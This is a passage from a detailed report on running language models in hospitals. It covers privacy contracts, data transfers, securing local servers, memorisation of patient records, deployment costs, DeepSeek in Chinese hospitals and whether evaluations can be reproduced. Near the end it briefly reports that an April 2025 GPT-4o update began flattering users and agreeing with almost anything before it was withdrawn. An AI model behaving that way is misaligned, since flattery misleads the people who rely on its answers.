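| Logs | Prompt and answer for up to 30 days, to detect misuse, or longer if the law or safety requires it | Server logs that the hospital controls |
| Saved conversation | Depends on the API function: none, 30 days or until someone deletes it | Up to 30 days |
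| Who could read it | Authorised staff of the supplier, in some cases | The hospital's system administrators |
| Use for training | Only if the customer opts in | Only if the hospital decides to |

Both limits are 30 days, so the main difference is who holds the copy. With the closed service, the hospital's programmers also affect how long a copy lasts through the function they choose. OpenAI's older chat function normally saves no conversation, while its newer Responses function keeps the answer for at least 30 days by default, so two departments using the same model could leave very different records.

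### The contracts that allow a closed service

The main US law on medical privacy is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces. Under HHS's guidance, *Cloud Computing*, a hospital may store or process patient data in a cloud if it signs a business associate agreement with the provider and follows HIPAA's other rules. The provider is then directly liable for protecting the data, even if it holds only encrypted data and has no key.

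HHS's *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions* (2013) lists ten requirements for the agreement. For example, the agreement must define how the supplier may use the data, require the supplier to report breaches, and bind any subcontractors to the same restrictions. When the contract ends, the supplier must return or destroy the data if feasible.

A hospital that uses a supplier without the agreement breaks the law, even if the supplier's security is good. HHS reached a settlement with one health organisation that had stored more than 3,000 people's data on a cloud server without an agreement. HIPAA does not give the hospital a right to audit the supplier, so a hospital that wants that right has to negotiate it.

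The belief that using closed models with patient data is illegal comes partly from an earlier period. In *Demystifying Large Language Models for Medicine*, Jin, Wan and colleagues (2024) advised against using OpenAI's API for patient data because it was typically not HIPAA-compliant, though they noted that Microsoft's Azure cloud and Anthropic offered compliant access. OpenAI now signs business associate agreements for its API too, but these do not cover, for example, models that search the live web, so a doctor's tool must not put patient details into such a search.

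The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) uses a similar arrangement. The hospital is the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data, and the supplier is a "processor", which works on the hospital's behalf. Article 28 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) requires a contract between them. The processor must follow the hospital's documented instructions, keep the data secure, get permission before it brings in other processors, and delete or return the data when the service ends. Unlike HIPAA, the GDPR also requires the contract to allow audits. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/915* (2021) provides standard clauses that hospitals can use instead of writing their own.

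A hospital may decline to use an outside service even when the contract is lawful. To use it, the hospital must also have a legal basis for using the data and must assess the risks. National rules on medical secrecy may be stricter than the GDPR, and Nowak and colleagues report that hospitals in many countries do not permit outside language models for clinical data. Staff at these hospitals may have no choice but a local model, even if the GDPR would allow an outside one.

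### What "zero retention" leaves out

Some suppliers offer *zero data retention*, under which they do not keep prompts and answers after processing them. This removes most of the 30-day copies, but customers need approval. OpenAI's version does not cover several functions, including file storage and fine-tuning, so if a hospital uploads letters to fine-tune a model, OpenAI keeps them until the hospital deletes them. Even for customers with zero retention, OpenAI scans images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected cases for human review.

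The supplier can also withdraw zero retention for particular models. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for its strongest models, starting with Claude Fable 5. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that the rule overrode customers' existing zero-retention agreements. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that misuse such as a cyberattack can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so checking each request separately and then discarding it would miss the pattern.

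Many customers in regulated industries objected. Anthropic has since developed a system that can keep the monitoring data in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys, without requiring review by Anthropic's staff. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can have zero retention on the Fable models until the system is ready, but the company may change or withdraw this temporary option. A hospital that approved a closed model on the condition of zero retention would therefore need to check the terms again with each new model.

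HIPAA does not require zero retention. A business associate agreement can cover data that the supplier keeps, but only if the hospital has set up its account correctly. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)*, the company's agreement covers its "HIPAA-ready" API with normal retention, but its regular API only with zero retention. A developer who sends patient letters through the regular API with normal retention is therefore not covered, even if the model is the same. The agreement also does not cover Claude bought through another cloud company, so a hospital that buys it that way needs to check that company's agreement.

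### Transfers abroad and the reach of American law

HIPAA allows storage outside the United States, though HHS tells hospitals to consider the extra risks. The GDPR is stricter about data that leaves the European Union. Data can go to American companies that participate in the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, for example, because the European Commission treats them as protecting it adequately.

The European Court of Justice struck down two earlier versions of that framework, in 2015 and 2020, because American surveillance did not meet European standards, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025). A lower EU court upheld the current version in September 2025. Philippe Latombe, a French politician, appealed the following month. He is asking the Court of Justice to annul the Commission's decision, according to the official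 notice on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

Another dispute concerns the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which helps enforce the framework. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the FTC can no longer be independent of the president. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, by the privacy campaign group noyb, argues that this has major implications for data transfers. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, reported that officials from both governments disagreed with noyb's view in November 2026. The officials have an interest in keeping the framework, and noyb campaigns against it, so a hospital should probably plan for either outcome. If the EU court annulled the adequacy decision, hospitals could still use standard contract clauses for transfers, but they would have to assess American surveillance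 law themselves.

Keeping the data in Europe avoids part of this problem. OpenAI can store and process text in Europe for approved customers, and charges 10% more to do so with eligible models released since March 2026. Account and usage data that contain no customer text may still go outside Europe.

However, under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American provider that receives a valid order must hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act also lets intelligence agencies target foreigners outside the United States and compel American providers to help. Rijo (2026) reports in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* that officials can use this power until March 2027, while Congress considers renewing the law.

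These orders can conflict with the GDPR. Article 29 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* lets a processor act only on the controller's instructions unless EU or member-state law requires otherwise. An American order doesn't meet that exception, so the supplier could be unable to obey both laws. Zero retention reduces the data a supplier has to hand over, but it does not stop an order that covers future messages. Encryption keys held by the customer protect stored copies, but the service must still decrypt the text to run the model on it.

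A court ruling could make a European hospital's arrangement with an American provider unlawful and force the hospital to stop using the service. This is a more likely harm than American agencies obtaining patient data, since they are unlikely to want many discharge letters. Running a model on the hospital's own server avoids both problems, which is the best legal argument for local models. Both problems remain if the hospital rents an open-weight model from an American cloud company.

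### How a local server can leak

On Bonn's server, one program runs the model, a web page lets staff type questions and stores their chats, other programs route traffic, and monitoring software records how the system is working. Much of this is free software that outside developers write and update. Each program runs in a *container*, which packages it with the files it needs and keeps it partly separate from the rest of the server.

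Nowak and colleagues assumed that an attacker might already control one of these parts, and planned how to keep the data in:

| Weak point | How data could get out | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Model file or the code that loads it | Hidden commands run when the server loads the model | An internal network with no route to the internet, and a firewall |
| Borrowed software | An attacker adds malicious code to a package or an update | The firewall and constant monitoring |
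| Link to the hospital's login system | An attacker sends data out through this permitted connection | A relay that connects only to fixed addresses and checks the other computer's identity |
| Chat page | An attacker uses a flaw in the page to run commands | Limited permissions for each program, and the firewall |
| Passwords and keys | An attacker reads them from the disk | Secrets held in memory, and as few writable folders as possible |

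A model file can be a risk because some formats can carry program code as well as the numerical weights, and this code runs when the server opens the file. A hospital that downloads a model from a public library is therefore trusting whoever uploaded it.

The design divides the system into three network zones. Staff reach an entry zone from the hospital's internal network. The chat page and the model sit in an inner zone with no route to the outside. An optional exit zone allows a few necessary connections, such as the one to the login system. The firewall runs on the server itself, outside the containers, so malicious code in one container would have to break out of that container before it could change the firewall's rules.

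Nowak and colleagues wrote automated tests for these barriers. The tests try to reach public internet addresses from inside the containers, check the firewall rules, and confirm that the entry point refuses connections not on its list. They also check that the system shuts containers down if a forbidden route to the outside opens. The system passed all the tests, and the hospital can repeat them after each software update, which might break an old protection. However, the tests cover only dangers the designers had thought of, and a hired team of attackers might find others.

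The isolation also does not protect data from people who can log in. Chats and logs on the server are a new store of patient data, and an administrator or someone with a stolen password might read them without sending anything to the internet. This is why the hospital's data protection officer required a 30-day limit on chat histories. The information security officer required a live audit. The works council, which represents employees, agreed on condition that use was voluntary and that the hospital did not collect statistics to monitor staff. With these approvals, doctors may enter patient data without first removing names and other identifying details.

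### The week-long pilot in Bonn

In July 2025, 22 radiologists, 17 of them still in training, used the system for a week in their normal work. It ran DeepSeek-R1 and offered ten ready-made prompts for tasks such as correcting reports, translating them and suggesting diagnosis codes. The monitoring software detected no outside connections. That is a good sign, but one week with at most two simultaneous requests provides little evidence of how the system would withstand a determined attack or handle thousands of users.

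The radiologists rated the system's stability at a median of 10 out of 10, but their opinions of the model's work varied more. Three of the 16 who used it to write conclusions from a report's findings, and two of the 18 who used it to correct reports, saw at least one *critical error*, meaning a mistake or omission that could have harmed a patient if left uncorrected.

Nobody reported a critical error in six of the ten tasks, including translation and rewriting reports for patients. Nowak and colleagues conclude that the model is most useful when it works from a given text. This is plausible, but too few people tried those tasks to show that they are safe. Only two people used the translation prompt, which got the highest rating for quality. Seven tried the prompt for rewriting reports for patients, and although none of them reported a critical error, as many as a third of all users could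 still encounter one. The study also relied on the radiologists to report errors, and they may have missed some.

### What a fine-tuned model can remember

A hospital that fine-tunes a model on patient records creates another way the data could leak, because the model can *memorise* parts of the records and repeat them. The model may learn the exact words of a passage, as well as the general pattern, if the passage is unusual or appears many times in the training data.

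The effect grows quickly as the probabilities rise. Suppose someone gives the model the words that come just before a 20-token passage containing a patient's name and diagnosis. The chance that the model writes the whole passage is the product of the probabilities it gives each correct token. If each probability is 0.5, the chance is about one in a million. At 0.9 it is 12%, and at 0.99 it is 82%. An attacker who can prompt the model thousands of times does not need a high chance on each attempt.

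This happens with general models. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues examined 1,800 pieces of text generated by OpenAI's GPT-2, chosen because they looked memorised, and confirmed that 604 came from its training data. Some contained people's names and contact details.

The evidence on medical records is more mixed. Also in 2021, Eric Lehman and colleagues trained BERT models on hospital notes into which they had inserted invented names. Using simple methods, they recovered little about which patient had which condition. But BERT models do not generate text, so they are a weak guide to today's models. In 2025 researchers at Yale and elsewhere tested models that do, including some fine-tuned on more than 13,000 inpatient records, and found memorisation in every kind of medical training they tried. Researchers who have the original records can find memorised text more easily than an outsider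 could, so these results do not show how often a real attacker would succeed.

Fine-tuning a closed model carries the same risk of memorisation, but the supplier can limit who uses the model and how often. If a hospital publishes the weights of a model it has tuned, anyone can query the model without limit, and the hospital cannot take the copies back. Publishing only a LoRA adapter does not solve this, because the adapter holds what the model learned from the records. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, decided in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data does not automatically count as anonymous. A hospital should therefore treat a model tuned on identifiable records much like the records themselves, unless it can show that nobody could realistically extract the records from it.

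This makes it harder for hospitals to share what their models have learned, as Toma and colleagues wanted their consortium to do. A hospital can reduce the risk by removing names and duplicates before training. But even Lausanne's specially trained RoBERTa missed some identifying details, and a rare disease combined with a date and a town can identify a patient without a name. The hospital can also plant invented patients in the training data and check whether the model repeats them. *Differential privacy* limits the effect of each record and adds random noise during training. This gives a mathematical limit on what the model can reveal about any one record, but usually makes the model less accurate.

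### Hospital security and supplier security

A large supplier can afford security staff that most hospitals cannot. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* describes encryption of stored data and an option for customers to control the encryption keys. A hospital that runs its own model has to provide these protections itself and install every security update.

Health services and their suppliers have both had serious breaches. In 2021 a ransomware attack on Ireland's public health service shut down hospital computer systems across the country. The largest known breach of American health data happened in 2024 at Change Healthcare, a supplier that processes payments for much of the American health system. Criminals got in through a login page that lacked multi-factor authentication and took data on about 190 million people. AI companies make basic security mistakes too. In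 January 2025 the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database containing users' chats open to the internet.

These cases cannot show which choice is safer for a language model. There are far more hospitals than suppliers, so hospitals would have more breaches even if they were just as secure. However, a single breach at a supplier can affect hundreds of hospitals. Bi and colleagues cite the average cost of a health-care data breach, $9.77 million, as an argument for local models, but a hospital's own servers can also be breached.

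Local models and closed services both add to the risk a hospital already has. The discharge letter is in the hospital's record system either way, and the hospital has to protect it there. A closed service creates another copy outside the hospital, at least briefly. A local model keeps the extra copy in the building but adds a server, which attackers could use to reach other systems if nobody maintains it. For a university hospital with a team like Bonn's, the local server probably adds less risk. A small clinic with nobody to install updates may be safer with a supplier under a proper contract, preferably with zero data retention.

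## What does it take to run a model inside a hospital, and what does it cost?

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes in unusual detail how the Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, put Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B into daily use in Epic, its patient-record system, first for 28 physicians and then for the whole hospital. The hospital chose to run a model locally because it wanted to customise and test it more thoroughly than suppliers' services allowed.

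### A model inside the patient record

A doctor at Saint-Luc opens a patient's record in Epic and starts the assistant from there. The chat page looks much like ChatGPT. Epic gives the assistant a temporary pass, which lets it read only what that doctor may already see. When the doctor types a question, the software adds background to the prompt:

- the date, the location, and the doctor's name and role
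- the patient's age, sex, allergies, chronic conditions, medicines and vaccinations
- up to 20 notes and reports from the hospital's own records, with a limit of 50,000 characters
- up to ten recent letters, consultation notes and scan reports from other providers, which come through the Brussels health network

The model can also search a local copy of part of PubMed, the main public database of medical research. It writes a search query, picks three documents from the results and reads them before it answers. Each answer links to its sources, which open inside Epic. Doctors can switch off individual sources and can turn off the model's step-by-step reasoning to get a faster reply.

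Much of the software is free. vLLM runs the model, LiteLLM distributes requests and enforces usage limits, and a simplified version of OpenWebUI provides the chat page. The hospital's internal procedures are stored in Microsoft's cloud, and the assistant reaches them through a gateway that gives access only to administrative documents without patient data.

### What staff used it for

The pilot lasted a month and involved 28 senior physicians from nine specialties, who started 482 conversations. Griot and colleagues report that 18 of the physicians (64%) used the assistant daily and that five gave up after trying it. "Daily" probably means most working days, because 18 physicians starting one conversation a day for 30 days would have produced 540.

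After the pilot, the hospital opened the assistant to physicians, nurses and students. Between 8 May and 13 October 2025, 1,028 people started 14,910 conversations and sent 20,225 messages. Just over half of these users (561) used it at least once a week after first trying it.

| Purpose | Pilot | Hospital-wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a particular fact | 29.2% | 36.8% |
| Summarising records | 29.5% | 26.5% |
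| Writing notes | 15.1% | 20.7% |
| Diagnosis or other clinical decisions | 25.1% | 11.0% |

Staff mostly wanted help with reading and writing. Emergency doctors, for example, used summaries to prepare for consultations, a task that takes them about 20 minutes per patient. The assistant occasionally helped with diagnosis too. When one doctor asked what could explain a patient's low blood oxygen, it suggested tuberculosis, which the team had not considered.

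The hospital-wide totals are modest for a hospital of this size, at about 94 conversations a day. The emergency department alone had 79,506 visits in 2024, or 218 a day. The average user started fewer than 15 conversations in five months.

Griot and colleagues deliberately did not measure patient outcomes or time saved, because that would have required a controlled study. Their results therefore show that staff will use such a tool, but not that it improves care or saves time. The assistant's error rate is also unknown, because the answers that staff chose to rate may not be typical. During the pilot, doctors rated 47 of 815 answers, 22 of them negatively. They most often complained that the model had left something out, and they reported only one invented statement. In hospital-wide use, staff rated fewer than 1% of answers, and 100 of their 190 ratings were negative.

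### How much memory a model needs

A hospital can estimate the memory for a model's weights with one multiplication:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

| Model size | 16 bits (2 bytes) | 8 bits (1 byte) | 4 bits (half a byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 235 billion parameters | 470 GB | 235 GB | 118 GB |
| 25 billion parameters | 50 GB | 25 GB | 13 GB |

Saint-Luc runs Qwen3-235B at 8 bits on a server with eight Nvidia H200 processors. Each processor has 141 gigabytes of memory, according to Laurent (2026) in *Data Center GPU Prices*, so the server has 1,128 gigabytes in total. The model's weights would fit on two processors.

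The model also needs working memory. For every token it has read, it stores intermediate results so that it does not have to recalculate them each time it writes a new token. Qwen3-235B has 94 layers and stores 1,024 numbers per token in each. At two bytes per number, this takes about 0.19 megabytes per token. A Saint-Luc prompt with 50,000 characters of notes might be 15,000 tokens long and take up nearly 3 gigabytes. Fifty such prompts at once would need about 145 gigabytes on top of the weights, so a hospital that buys only enough memory to load the model may be able to serve very few users.

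Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 22 billion parameters for each token, but the server still needs enough memory for all 235 billion. Every layer selects experts again for each token, and the selection isn't known in advance. A long text, or many users at once, will soon require most of the experts. If the weights were on a disk, the server would have to keep fetching them, and answers would be very slow.

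The formula is also a quick check on published hardware advice. *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 160 gigabytes of processor memory for the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Even at 4 bits per parameter, the model's weights take up about 336 gigabytes, so a hospital that followed this advice could not run it properly.

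The accuracy lost to quantisation depends partly on how coarsely the weights are rounded. An 8-bit number can take 256 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so 4-bit rounding usually moves each weight further from its trained value. Griot and colleagues write that the 8-bit version did not compromise quality, but they report no comparison with the 16-bit version. In 2024 Eldar Kurtic and colleagues compared compressed versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 models on general tests and found almost no loss with a similar 8-bit format and small losses with 4-bit weights. Even if the average loss is small, the loss could be larger on rare diseases or on notes in French.

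### Serving several departments from one server

A server processes many requests at once as a batch, adding one token to every answer in each round. A larger batch makes better use of the processor, but each round takes longer. In *From Overloaded to Guaranteed*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia A100 processor and found that a round took 47 milliseconds with 384 requests and 57 milliseconds with 512.

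They looked at four hospital services that share a server, each with its own limits on waiting time:

| Service | Longest wait for the first token | Longest gap between tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Directing patients to the right department | 2 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Questions before the consultation | 2 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Diagnostic help for the doctor | 1 second | 0.05 seconds |
| Drafting the medical record | 1 second | 0.05 seconds |

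All four services share one base model, each with its own LoRA adapter. The server cannot merge four adapters into one set of weights, so it calculates each service's correction separately, which slows it down. In the tests, this reduced the amount of text the server could process by 44.6% on average, or by 23.8% with software designed for adapters. The services with the strictest limits began to exceed them above 10 requests per second, and all four often exceeded theirs above 12.

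Zhang, Zhao and colleagues wrote a scheduling program, HALO, to reduce these delays. It runs the base model and the adapters at the same time on different parts of the processor, and lets a request with a looser time limit skip a round when another is urgent. HALO processed 19.5% to 29.5% more text than the best existing methods and cut the longest waits for a first token by a factor of two to five. The tests used public collections of text instead of a hospital's own traffic, so the gains in a hospital could differ.

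Saint-Luc is far from needing such a program. Its server can handle about two requests per second, and staff send an average of 127 messages a day. At full speed, the server could answer a day's messages in about a minute, or several if each message requires several calls to the model. Spare capacity does not guarantee a quick answer, however. One doctor in the pilot complained of getting no response after three minutes.

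### The work a supplier would otherwise do

A hospital that runs a model locally has to do the supplier's work itself, such as keeping the server running, replacing broken parts and adding capacity when demand grows. In *Making shiny objects illuminating* (2025), an editorial on American health systems, Zhang, Zou and colleagues write that hospitals need specialised IT teams, clinical oversight, regular security audits and continuous monitoring.

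Before Saint-Luc changes its model, the project team tests the new version on the MedQA examination questions and on its own standard tasks. Physicians from several specialties then try it in real work for a fixed period, and the team decides from their feedback whether to release it to everyone. The team also records which version produced each answer and meets monthly to review reported problems. Because staff report few problems, Griot and colleagues suggest checking random samples of conversations or using a second model to look for unsafe answers.

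Support at night is expensive because a week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes more than four full-time employees, even before holidays and sick leave. Few hospitals would hire that many people to support a chat assistant. Saint-Luc's assistant is optional, so if it fails at night, a doctor can still read the record. A hospital that used a model to sort emergency patients would need faster support or a reliable way of working without the model.

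A hospital that uses a closed model still has to connect it to the record system, choose which documents it receives, train staff and check the answers. A fair cost comparison should therefore count only the extra staff who look after the local server and its software.

### When a local server pays for itself

A local server costs roughly the same each month however much the hospital uses it, while the bill for an API rises with every message. The volume at which the two cost the same is:

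break-even volume = F ÷ (p − c)

Here F is the fixed monthly cost of the local system, p is the API price per million tokens, and c is the local running cost per million tokens, mainly extra electricity. The result is in millions of tokens per month.

Suppose each message has 15,000 tokens of input, as a long prompt at Saint-Luc might, and 1,000 tokens of output, including the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. OpenAI charges $2 and $10 for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model. The cheapest, GPT-6 Luna, costs $0.10 and $0.50, according to the computing company Yotta Labs (2026). One message would cost 20 cents with Astra, 4 cents with Sol and 0.2 cents with Luna. The average price across input and output tokens would be $12.50, $2.50 and $0.125 per million.

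Saint-Luc's server cost $400,000. Hyperbolic's *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?* gives a price of $300,000 to $330,000 for a server with eight H200 processors, and the manufacturer Supermicro lists one from €273,766. In an example from ThePricer, data-centre space costs $106,142 over three years, or about $2,950 a month. For smaller models, Griot and colleagues estimate that a hospital could buy or rent suitable hardware for less than $50,000.

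The calculation below assumes that a server lasts four years and that an engineer costs $150,000 a year, including overheads. It compares a small local model with Luna and a large one with Sol. The two electricity figures and the small hospital's space and repair costs are rough guesses.

| | Small hospital | Large hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Server, per month | $1,040 (price $50,000) | $6,880 (price $330,000) |
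| Space, cooling and repairs, per month | $330 | $2,950 |
| Extra staff, per month | $3,130 (a quarter of one engineer) | $25,000 (two engineers) |
| Fixed cost per month (F) | $4,500 | $34,830 |
| API price per million tokens (p) | $0.125 | $2.50 |
| Local running cost per million tokens (c) | $0.025 | $0.10 |
| Break-even tokens per month | 45 billion | 14.5 billion |
| Break-even messages per month | 2.8 million | 907,000 |

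The small hospital would have to send about one message every second, day and night, before its server became cheaper than Luna. At 2,000 messages a month, it would pay Luna's supplier about $4. Even if its local model were good enough to replace Sol, the hospital would have to send about 114,000 messages a month to break even.

The large hospital would need 907,000 messages a month to break even, while Saint-Luc's staff sent about 3,900. At current prices, five months of their messages would have cost about $800 with Sol or $4,000 with Astra. The bill would be higher if many messages required several calls to the model, but even ten times as much would be far below the price of the server. At Saint-Luc's volume, a hospital would break even only if Sol became more than 200 times as expensive.

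Automated tasks could add volume, though perhaps less than a hospital expects. Summarising every emergency visit at Saint-Luc would add only about 6,600 messages a month. Running the diagnostic agent of Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues five times per patient, with up to ten turns each time, could add far more, up to 330,000 calls a month. If those calls were as long as the messages assumed here, a local server would cost less than Astra (the break-even point is about 176,000 messages) but still more than Sol.

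Staff make up 72% of the large hospital's fixed cost. If its existing engineers could look after the server at no extra cost, it would break even with Sol at about 256,000 messages. A hospital can also spread the cost by using the server for other work. Saint-Luc uses its own for coding diagnoses, training models and research, so the assistant accounts for only part of the $400,000.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues reach a result much more favourable to local servers. For 648,000 requests a day, they compare a one-time hardware cost of $150,000 with about $900,000 a year at GPT-4o's prices. That volume is about 5,000 times what Saint-Luc's staff sent, and the comparison leaves out staff costs. The models they tested have at most about 30 billion parameters, so Luna is probably a fairer comparison than GPT-4o. At Luna's prices, the same volume would cost about $42,000 a year, and the server would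 take three and a half years to pay for itself, even ignoring staff and electricity costs.

Therefore, few hospitals are likely to save money by running a model for their own staff. A hospital may still pay more for privacy, for a model that does not change, or for hardware its researchers can use.

### DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

Chinese hospitals began installing local models on a large scale soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counted installations reported on the websites and WeChat accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals. The first it found was on 10 February. A month later there were 37 installations in 33 hospitals, and by late June there were 58 in 48 hospitals.

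Figures for the whole country are less certain. The Star's *DeepSeek’s AI in hospitals is ‘too fast, too soon’* (2025) reported that at least 300 hospitals were using DeepSeek by early March 2025. The newsletter China Innovation Watch later put the number above 700 but named no source.

Lv and colleagues found that these hospitals ran different versions of the model. Five of the six top-ranked hospitals that named a version used the full model, as did two of ten other hospitals. The other eight used smaller versions with 70 or 32 billion parameters. Lv and colleagues estimate that the 32-billion-parameter version costs 100,000 to 300,000 yuan a year and the full model at least 2 million yuan, or roughly $280,000. They add that maintaining a fully local system may cost more than a million yuan a year.

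An early report, *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (2025), describes a 40-fold gain in the efficiency of patient follow-up. But a group that included Wong Tien Yin, the founding head of Tsinghua University's medical schools, warned in *JAMA* that hospitals were moving too fast. According to The Star, the group feared that doctors would rely too heavily on plausible but wrong answers, and that careful doctors would lose time checking them. The group also pointed out that local installation makes each hospital responsible for security, which many are poorly equipped to handle.

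The hospitals' own announcements partly support this criticism. Of the 58 installations that Jiang and colleagues found, 35 were meant to help with diagnosis and 23 with treatment. Hospitals reported testing the system beforehand in only 21 cases and gave results in 13. None explained how they had tested it. Only five announcements mentioned risks and how to deal with them. Some hospitals may have run tests without reporting them, so these figures do not show how many skipped testing.

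Hospitals had little published evidence to reassure them when they installed DeepSeek. Jiang and colleagues found 27 studies of the model on clinical cases, but only two appeared before April 2025, and none tested a version that a hospital had installed. Half of the studies used about 21 cases or fewer. *Expert consensus on the deployment of DeepSeek in medical institutions* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave detailed guidance on testing, monitoring and emergency plans, but it was published in May, when many leading hospitals had already installed the model. A year later, Zhang and colleagues' review in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (2026) found that most of the evidence was still of low quality and came from simulations.

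Some hospitals have since developed their own systems. China Daily's *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* (2026) reports that Med-Go, a model developed by doctors at Shanghai's East Hospital, is in use at 46 community health centres in the city and more than 30 major hospitals elsewhere. West China Hospital in Chengdu says that its documentation program produced more than 1.1 million medical records in 2025 and saved doctors over 300,000 hours. That is about 16 minutes saved per record, which is plausible for a long note, but the total is the hospital's own estimate.

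Staff may not use a model that their hospital has installed. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Application, Educational Value, and Ethical Concerns of DeepSeek in Healthcare*, surveyed 571 medical professionals at 102 Chinese institutions. About 43% said that their institution had installed DeepSeek, with a higher share in the east (47.6%) than in the centre (29.3%) or west (23.1%). Yet 80.4% of all respondents had never used it to help write clinical records. Even if everyone who had used it for records worked at an institution that had installed it, about half of the respondents at those institutions had never done so. The survey recruited people through professional networks and online platforms, so it may not represent Chinese hospitals overall.

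## Can evaluations of closed and open-weight models be reproduced?

The DeepSeek studies available to Chinese hospitals did not test the versions the hospitals had installed. Before relying on such a study, a hospital would want to repeat it on its own copy of the model. Sugihara and colleagues list reproducibility as an advantage of open models, but the size of that advantage depends on what the hospital wants to repeat.

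### Same output, same score, same conclusion

The strictest aim in reproducing an evaluation is to get the same output, word for word. A hospital might want this when it investigates why a model gave dangerous advice. A looser aim is to get about the same score, even if individual answers differ. The aim that matters most for patients is to reach the same conclusion on new cases, for example that a tool is accurate enough to use.

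| Aim | What it requires | With a closed model | With open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same output | The same model, prompt, software and hardware, and the same order of calculation | Rarely possible | Possible with special software |
| Same score | The same model, test and scoring method, and enough questions to average out chance | Possible while the supplier keeps the version in service | Possible if the first team recorded its settings |
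| Same conclusion | New patients, preferably from another hospital | Possible, even with a newer model | Possible, even with a newer model |

Individual outputs vary more than one would expect from most published scores. Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues ran their agent on an open-weight model with the temperature set to 0.01, which removes nearly all deliberate randomness. Even so, its five diagnoses per patient agreed closely enough for it to act alone in only about half of the 551 emergency cases. Some of the differences may have been in wording, and the agent's overall accuracy hardly changed from run to run.

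Stelling, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models on Cognitive Aptitude Testing*, ran eight models five times each on the same questions from the German admission test for medical students. They measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two runs agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. The models' averages ranged from 0.21 to 0.68. If kappa compares right and wrong answers, a model that scores 64% with a kappa of 0.21 switches between right and wrong on more than a third of the questions when it retakes the test. Its total score may hardly change, because the gains and losses cancel out. The test measures reasoning and includes picture puzzles, so agreement on clinical questions could be higher.

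Repeating a test also doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having few patients in it. On the 990 harder cases in the study by Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues, Qwen-3.5's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.92 percentage points between runs. The margin of error from having only 990 cases is about 2.8 points, however many times the test is run.

### Closed models that change under the same name

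In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published the best-known evidence that closed models change, a comparison of the March and June versions of GPT-4. The model's accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% to 51%. The share of its code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, and its score on American medical licensing questions fell by about four points. GPT-3.5 got better at identifying prime numbers over the same months.

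Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study had measured a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. For example, the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, and the test counted that as a failure. The objection is fair, but a hospital's software would still have broken if it expected plain code or a diagnosis in a fixed format. The two versions also had separate dates in OpenAI's API, so the study shows what happens to someone who asks for "GPT-4" and gets whichever version is current, not that a dated version changed in secret.

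A medical example from the same period is weaker evidence. Sandmann, Riepenhausen and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic analysis of ChatGPT, Google search and Llama 2*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 how to treat a patient with a rare tumour that raises blood pressure. The answers named the right two kinds of drug but omitted the warning that giving the beta blocker first can raise the pressure further. When the team entered the question again after finishing the study, the answer had the drugs in the right order. Sandmann and colleagues thought that OpenAI had probably improved the model. Chance could explain the change just as well, because the models' output is partly random. The team would have had to ask the question many times on both dates to tell the two explanations apart.

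By 2025 suppliers were documenting such changes themselves. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and users found that it had begun to flatter them and agree with almost anything. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later. It had also changed the *system prompt*, the instructions a supplier puts before every conversation, which users normally cannot see. A researcher who tested "GPT-4o" on the website that week and again in May would have tested two different products.

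Websites can also switch models between questions. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT routed each request to either a fast model or a slower one that reasons at length. Stelling and colleagues used every model through its public website with default settings, so their results for GPT-5 may mix the two. This might explain part of the poor agreement between runs, but nobody outside OpenAI could check.

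### What a dated version fixes

A researcher can avoid most of these problems by using the API and specifying a dated version, such as the GPT-4o of 6 August 2024. The supplier promises not to replace the weights of a dated version, and the API does not add the website's system prompt.

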